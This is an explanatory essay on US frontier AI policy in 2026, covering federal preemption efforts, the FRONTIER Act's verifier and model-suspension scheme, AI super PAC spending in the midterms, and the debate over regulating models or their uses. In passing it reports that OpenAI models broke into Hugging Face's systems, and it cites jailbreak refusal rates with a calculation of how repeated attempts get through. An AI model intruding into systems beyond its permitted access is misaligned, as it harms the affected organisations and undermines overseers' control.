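2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of compulsory disclosure.
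3. States on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money.
4. The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission were to consider whether their own powers could override state laws.
5. White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws but leave child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI alone.

The exception for child safety in the fifth step suggests that the White House had learned from the summer and was trying to remove the strongest group in the alliance from the dispute. The order did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later.

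The order has so far had one partial success in court, in xAI's case against Colorado, which the Justice Department joined. That case concerned a discrimination law, and no court ruled on a contested safety duty. Alan Butler's privacy group EPIC has fought every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

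EPIC's view that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws is mostly right as a matter of law, though agencies can preempt state law where Congress has given them that power. Nobody has identified a statute that clearly gives any agency such power over frontier models. In practice, the order's strongest tool may be the cost of litigation, which burdens a small state more than California. As of July 2026, lawmakers drafting the main bill in Congress were still working on a clause to displace SB 53, which suggests that they did not expect the order to do it.

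### The price of preemption

In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is an interstate matter that touches on national security. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. In June two members of the House proposed something closer to a trade, with limits on states in exchange for requirements on companies. Later proposals limited states less or required more of companies.

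| Proposal | What states would lose | What companies would have to do in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025 | The same, for five years, with exceptions | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Publish safety plans, report incidents, hire auditors and licensed verifiers |
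| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | The same, for fewer companies, and stop using a model if ordered to |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent still unsettled | Design models to prevent catastrophe, and accept a federal power to block release |

#### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI had published its own blueprint on 2 June, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

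Many of the draft's requirements came from the state laws it would displace. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow safety plans, and the threshold for catastrophic risk was the same as SB 53's. The draft went further than California by requiring outside audits, letting the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the plans, and raising the maximum penalty to $1 million a day. A violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

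The bill would also create independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to judge whether a developer was managing catastrophic risk well enough. It would raise the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, from $15 million to $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and sue under the federal law.

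In return, states would lose the power to pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use and sell AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that laws on companion chatbots would survive but that the three state laws on frontier AI might not. Trahan's office described those three laws as "federalized", though Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

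The draft would also have displaced laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. These included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI services to mark the images, audio and video they generate. Trahan's office defended displacing AB 2013 on the ground that it applies to every developer, including open-source volunteers and start-ups. But artists and others who wanted to know what was in the training data would have lost that law and received safety plans instead.

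In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines" and that a law written by both parties would survive changes of government. The case for a federal law is stronger for catastrophic risk than for most other AI policy. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers every state. Serious testing for such risks requires classified knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons, which the federal government holds, and a state such as California cannot order a nuclear laboratory to test a model.

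Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. ARI had begun advertising in Trahan's state before the draft appeared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but did not think it was worth giving up state laws on child safety and consumer protection. He may have overstated how many of those laws the draft would override, since it spared laws on the use of AI, but ARI and others doubted that courts would interpret the preemption so narrowly.

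Not all safety advocates opposed the draft. LawAI, a legal research group that works on AI, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. The group advised Congress not to pass the text as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

#### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that almost exactly matched LawAI's advice, though the record does not show that the advice was the reason. According to Capitol Releases, feedback led them to narrow the preemption and sharpen the rules on audits and reports. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July.

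The FRONTIER Act's requirements increase with a company's revenue and AI spending. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent, must also hire a licensed verifier.

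The FRONTIER Act's new test would classify some companies differently from the state laws. A start-up that raises $3 billion, trains a frontier model and has $60 million in annual revenue avoids the full duties in California and New York because its revenue is far below $500 million, but it would count as large under the Act. A company with $600 million in revenue that has spent only $800 million on AI would face fewer duties under the Act than in California.

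For the very largest companies, the verification works as follows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses verifiers, and the developer hires one.
2. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time. It assesses whether the developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
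3. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
5. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order costs up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

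The second step is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is 100 expected deaths, and its developer expects it to save 1,000 lives through better medicine. On a simple reading, its benefits outweigh its risk, although many people would refuse that gamble. The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, as companies do with financial auditors. Evidently in response to this problem, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

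The fourth step, which would let a cabinet secretary halt a company's work on a model, is stronger than anything in the state laws. A Republican and a Democrat proposed the bill two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He had vetoed it partly because he thought its standards were too strict. Unlike SB 1047, the new bill would not require a developer to hold back a model that the developer itself judged too risky.

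The preemption clause is also narrower than the one in the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. The list does not include laws on training data, laws protecting children, or general laws such as negligence. However, the summary does not mention the June draft's three-year limit on preemption. If the new preemption is permanent, it may restrict states more than the June draft would have, even though it covers fewer subjects.

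According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), a coalition of independent AI safety organizations and companies endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did not join them. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations, although the June draft had protected them from retaliation. The bill had bipartisan support but did not advance, and LegiScan's record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action after its referral to the committees.

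#### The Senate talks

By September, members of both parties wanted to be seen to act, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and leaders and researchers at AI companies had given public warnings. On 16 September, three Republican and seven Democratic House members, including Trahan and Obernolte, asked their leaders to treat the incidents as "warning shots" and advance the bills that were ready. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill.

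In the most important talks, which were private, Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill for the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters reported from four anonymous sources, two of them Senate aides. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

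A duty of care is close to the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047, which Cruz's allies in the industry had fought two years earlier. Blackburn had also proposed a duty of care, but hers concerned foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The senators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would hold. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Nobody had published a text, so the reports show only what negotiators were willing to discuss.

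Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson did not get a bill passed. By late September, the only measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

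### Why a trade replaced the moratorium

Proposals to preempt state laws without imposing federal duties failed twice before anyone in Congress combined preemption with such duties. This was largely because of the Senate's rules. Once sponsors could no longer use the budget process, they needed Democratic votes, and Democrats had no reason to give up state laws without getting something in return.

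Opponents of the moratorium also strengthened the safety groups' position in Congress by letting the states legislate first. In May 2025 there were no state laws on frontier models to trade for federal rules. A year later developers were already complying with SB 53 and had to prepare for a New York law, and a third was on its way in Illinois. Federal versions of those duties would add little to the costs of companies that already met them, and a single regulator would save them some trouble. OpenAI's proposal for a federal version of the state laws is consistent with this reasoning.

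Dangerous incidents probably led lawmakers to demand more in exchange for preemption but did not create the exchange itself. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview but before the Hugging Face break-in, so the basic exchange did not depend on the break-in. The power to suspend models appears in their July bill, and the Senate's provision for blocking releases came after the break-in.

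Free-market thinkers have only partly changed their position on federal AI regulation. After Maria Cantwell published a framework for frontier AI, Londono (2026) wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it preempted state law. Two years earlier, many of Cato's allies had argued that existing law was enough.

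### Trump's change of tone

Trump made his "hoax" remark in mid-September, while the senators were negotiating. The "AI Force" he promised at the time became the "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

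The president did change how he described the problem, since someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no use for guardrails, but a change in policy is harder to find. None of these statements committed him to a binding duty, and the June order he had already signed, with its voluntary reviews, went about as far. It is also unclear why he changed his description. He spoke of guardrails around the time of an election that went badly for his party, but also after a month of warnings from people inside the AI companies. His condition about China repeats what his advisers had argued all along.

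The president's words matter because he can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this veto power will push the next Congress towards light rules, since its members want what Londono calls heavy-handed regulation and the White House does not.

### After the election

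Democrats will hold both houses of Congress from January 2027. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish AI guardrails quickly, and that one suggestion was a special committee. The agency published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) on 4 December.

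The bargaining over state law has shifted towards keeping stronger state laws. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Proposals that month would set federal duties as a minimum and let states keep stronger laws. Under such a law, New York could have restored its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, a step the July bill might have prevented.

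That is a good deal for the safety groups and a poor one for companies that wanted a single rulebook, so it may not last. Democrats will have the votes to start a bill, but they will still need some Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. Preemption is the main thing they can offer him. He has little reason to sign unless they give up enough of the states' power, but giving up too much will lose them the support of ARI and the state officials who defeated the moratorium.

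In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on the law and national security website *Lawfare*, Smith and two co-writers (2026) write that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. SB 53 remains in force in the meantime, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January.

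## Super PACs and the 2026 US midterm elections

The 2026 midterms, in which the Democrats won their new majorities, were the first national election in which the people who build and finance AI spent heavily to shape its regulation. Two networks did most of this spending in races for Congress. One wanted a single, light set of federal rules and the other wanted stronger safeguards, and both supported Democrats and Republicans.

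### The method borrowed from crypto

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and Andreessen Horowitz. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake builds a huge fund, spends it on allies and possible allies in both parties, and punishes candidates who favour rules it opposes. Many of the allies are certain to win anyway, so the group gains grateful legislators and a high success rate to advertise.

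No super PAC can spend $10 million against each of the 535 members of Congress, but one conspicuous defeat may worry many of them. This works only if politicians believe the money caused the defeat.

The 2024 elections gave opponents of AI regulation some reason to believe that super PAC spending could influence Congress. The crypto industry had spent more than $130 million through super PACs, including Fairshake, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Congress then passed a major digital currency law that the industry wanted. But Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so Brown might have lost without Fairshake's spending.

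By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. The figure comes from *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), published by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics.

### Leading the Future and Meta

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had advised Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The donors named in news stories are Brockman and various investors, not OpenAI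 itself, though the stories often treat the network as OpenAI's.

In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported a total of just over $75 million, based on federal filings. The higher figure probably includes money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

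Meta acted separately and concentrated on the states, which produce most AI laws. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas, and it joined Google in a separate $10 million committee for Californian legislators. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, also reports that most of the more than 175 AI super PAC advertisements in a watchdog's library did not discuss AI.

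### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded the rival network in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The network centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors. It has ties to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

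Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others set AI policy. The gifts were made on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. A spokesman told CNBC that the money was for educating the public about AI policy (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

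The condition is weaker than it seems, because if Anthropic's money pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June. That money may all have come from other donors, but outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own directly to a Public First super PAC, and the condition did not apply to that donation.

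Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting.

The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future told CNBC that it wanted a consistent national framework and supported the RAISE Act as signed. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Both networks backed the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran advertisements praising him for apparently opposing federal preemption.

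### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future made an early example of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, announcing in late 2025 that it would oppose his campaign for an open seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary would decide the race. Bores had been an engineer at Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors.

The network's decision to target Bores looks odd because it supported the final RAISE Act. CNBC attributed the decision to Bores's push for a stricter version than the one the governor signed. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, thought the network was also warning politicians that they could expect to become targets if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First, by contrast, wanted legislators to know that they would have protection if they led such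 a push.

Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups:

- The $27 million in Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, covers every AI super PAC. About $8 million went against Bores and $19 million for him.
- Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks. It roughly matches Jenkins's breakdown, in which Public First's Democratic super PAC spent $13 million for Bores. Most of the remaining $6 million for Bores came from a group outside both networks, and $285,000 came from Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that Democratic operatives had started with money from AI workers.
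- Stan gives about $15 million for Public First, which would bring the two networks to about $23 million. Nobody has explained the difference from Sledge's count.

By every count, Bores's supporters outspent his AI-industry opponents. He still lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Neither network had backed Lasher, who told the two AI companies in his victory speech that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

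If Leading the Future wanted to keep the RAISE Act's supporters out of Congress, it failed, because Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the law and also wanted a moratorium on building data centres (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). If it only wanted to stop the law's main author, it succeeded, but its $8 million may not have been the reason. Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City.

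Leading the Future's attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigned for the RAISE Act, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in crediting the attack, and Bores might have gained support as the campaign went on anyway. But *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) made a similar argument the day before the vote, when Bores had not yet lost. The Leading the Future network also did not publicly celebrate his defeat.

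The $19 million for Bores is just as hard to interpret. It bought name recognition and a close second place, but Public First did not get what Kovacevich said it wanted, which was to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. When Carson claimed afterwards that the race had raised AI safety as an issue, Kovacevich answered, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed", in an article that Encode AI reposted.

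### Winning where victory was likely

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come, according to CNBC. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost.

These win records are impressive mainly if the candidates might otherwise have lost. Leading the Future often spent on Republican primaries in reliably Republican districts, sometimes backing a candidate Trump had already endorsed. In March it spent at least $500,000 on each of three such primaries, and its candidates won all three (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)).

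Money can still matter in such a race, because voters choosing between several little-known members of their own party cannot rely on party labels and may first hear of a candidate through an advertisement. The network's advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer who won in March, called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The network may have helped Gober win, but his voters did not choose him for his views on AI.

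The one defeat came in Illinois, where the networks spent against each other. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty to fraud in 2013, and Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1 million opposing him (Fortune, 2026). Jackson's conviction was also a liability, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of either side's spending.

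Fairshake's overall success rate in 2026 hides a weaker record in competitive races. Its spokesman said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), by Molly White, a journalist who tracks crypto and AI money in elections, sorts the races by how close they were. It found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and its money was hardly needed. In the 18 competitive races, where the money might have made a difference, it won 10, or 56 per cent.

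### November

Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and its network had $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The network eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign watchers told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. The network may also have wanted to save money for 2028 or to gain goodwill where it cost little.

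The network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close race, backing the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending there at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million.

White found that the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto accounts for most of this, since it spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown won. AI groups had put money into nine of the twelve:

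| Race | AI group and whom it supported or opposed | Amount | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
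| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future, for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
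| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks. Four House races were still too close to call, including one in Montana where Leading the Future had backed the Republican.

The results in the table mostly follow party. Every Republican an AI group supported in these races lost except Ricketts, and the groups that opposed a Republican won. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts on election night. They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that big spenders with no particular interest in AI policy also did badly. Republicans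 in close races that year could expect to lose with or without AI money.

Public First's win in Colorado has the same explanation. Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans, had campaigned on AI regulation, and a super PAC financed by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had spent $977,000 on his primary. But he was also a Democrat challenging a Republican in a swing district in a very good year for Democrats.

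Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign. That total probably includes advertising by its nonprofit, because White's tracker lists $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future accounts for at least $34 million of that, which leaves at most $45 million for the others. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although it had also backed Republicans who lost. Leading the Future could cite its primary wins. In March, its spokesman had described the three winners as future "champions for innovation in Congress", but one of them, Buckhout, lost in November to the Democratic incumbent. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

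### Data centres, jobs and the polls

The networks had copied the crypto industry's method, but most voters had no strong feelings about crypto, whereas AI affected their electricity bills, their towns and perhaps their jobs. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the effects on the environment and their quality of life. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night.

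Neither network had caused this anger, and advertising could do little about it. A super PAC can introduce voters to an unknown candidate, but persuading them to want a data centre next door is much harder, and the industry's advertisements mostly did not try. The money also gave opponents a campaign issue. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop a transparency bill, attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign for Utah's state Senate and won.

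There is little evidence on whether the threat of spending deterred legislators. Congress considered stricter AI bills after Bores's defeat than before it, so not everyone was deterred, but nobody can count the bills that cautious legislators decided not to introduce. A legislator looking at New York would have seen $8 million spent attacking the sponsor of a safety law and more than twice as much spent defending him.

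Polls from 2026 are a better guide than the elections to public opinion on regulation, though not a precise one. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A Politico poll, which Political Bytes (2026) summarized, found two-thirds of Americans in favour of either strict regulation or broad principles for the industry. That figure combines two quite different positions, since Public First would choose strict regulation and Leading the Future could readily accept broad principles.

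Most people also did not base their vote on AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg. Data centres mattered more in some places. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes them as a "convenient proxy" for wider worries about the economy.

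Someone can vote against a data centre because of its water use and have no opinion about whether developers should test their models for biological weapons risks. That voter might even dislike AI safety laws. Supporters of frontier AI laws, meanwhile, can want more data centres in America to stay ahead of China. Opposition to data centres is therefore good evidence that AI companies are unpopular, but weak evidence of support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

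The candidates' positions also do little to show what voters thought of AI regulation. In the New York race, where AI safety law mattered most, the two leading candidates had both sponsored the same law, so voters who cared about it could choose either. In November, a vote for Andrews or Rutinel was also a vote on Trump, prices and control of Congress. The Kansas race came closer to a test, because Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing Democrats would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost, but with only $81,000 of AI money in a statewide race, few Kansans can have seen the advertisement.

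## Is the danger established, and should the law reach the model or its use?

Supporters and opponents of safety laws disagree first about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a question that few of the 2026 election advertisements discussed. Many opponents accept that the law should punish people who do harm with AI, but would not regulate the building of models. Supporters also want to impose duties on the companies that build the models, because they think some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. The choice between these approaches depends partly on what the models can do, and the evidence about that changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

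### The argument for regulating use

Open-source developers, free-market writers and some academics have all made versions of this argument:

1. Severe harm from AI is conjecture. AI has never caused an epidemic, so nobody can work out the odds from past cases.
2. A model is a general tool. The ability to write a program or explain biology serves students and criminals alike.
3. Harm arises when somebody uses the model, and it depends on facts about the user and the target that the developer doesn't know.
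4. The law should therefore punish harmful uses, and governments should strengthen the defences that attackers have to get past.

The most careful version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

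Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on the gap between inventing a technology and using it. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators already oversee hospitals and airlines. They also argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Their example is a robot that steals paperclips because it was told to fetch some as quickly as possible, which would lead its owner to switch it off and redesign it.

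Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. They also classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, as speculative. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation could rule it out.

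Their last argument is that the state, in a liberal democracy, should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They report that many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences and bans on open-weight models, which they group under "nonproliferation". They argue that such rules would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. But they support disclosure by developers, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which make up most of SB 53. Their argument therefore counts against SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but hardly at all against SB 53, which replaced it. A reviewer in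 Jotwell, a journal in which law professors discuss recent scholarship, pointed out that the argument also doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### The supporters' answer

Supporters reply that punishment works only on people who fear it and whom the police can reach. It does little to deter a hacker in a country that refuses extradition, a foreign intelligence service, or somebody willing to die in the attack. Compensation also fails when the culprit cannot pay.

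They also argue that the developer is best placed to act. Only the developer can examine a model before anyone uses it, and one repair there protects everybody, as Philipp Hacker argued about the AI Act. Users and the police could not, for example, have made the improvement that OpenAI reports between two of its models. In tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent.

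The same figures show the limits of refusals. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would get through with a probability of

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and puts stricter limits on those it considers higher-risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think refusals are inherently weak, because a model usually lacks the context to tell a harmful request from an innocent one.

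Supporters can also use Narayanan and Kapoor's account of speculative risk to argue that if research can show whether a danger is real, a law requiring developers to test for it is an easy way to find out. The two themselves favour "evidence-seeking policies", so the remaining disagreement is about what the state may do before the evidence is available.

### A fraud and a weapon

Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to pose as a company's finance director and persuade staff to pay a false invoice. The gang searches social media for employees' names, picks its targets and uses any passwords that people give away. The chatbot receives only a request for a polite email about an overdue bill. EFF raised this difficulty about SB 1047.

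Defences further along work better. Suppose the gang sends 100,000 messages, a spam filter stops 99 per cent of them, and 2 per cent of the people who see the rest lose $500 each. The gang takes

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × $500 = $10,000

If the chatbot's better writing doubled the share of people fooled, the gang would take $20,000. A filter that stopped 99.5 per cent of the messages would bring that back to $10,000, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Fraud is already a crime, banks can sometimes reverse a payment, and a victim can sue. These remedies work less well when the gang is abroad, but that was true before chatbots. The developer can still help by closing an account that produces thousands of similar invoices. That duty concerns how it runs its service and requires no judgment on whether to release the model.

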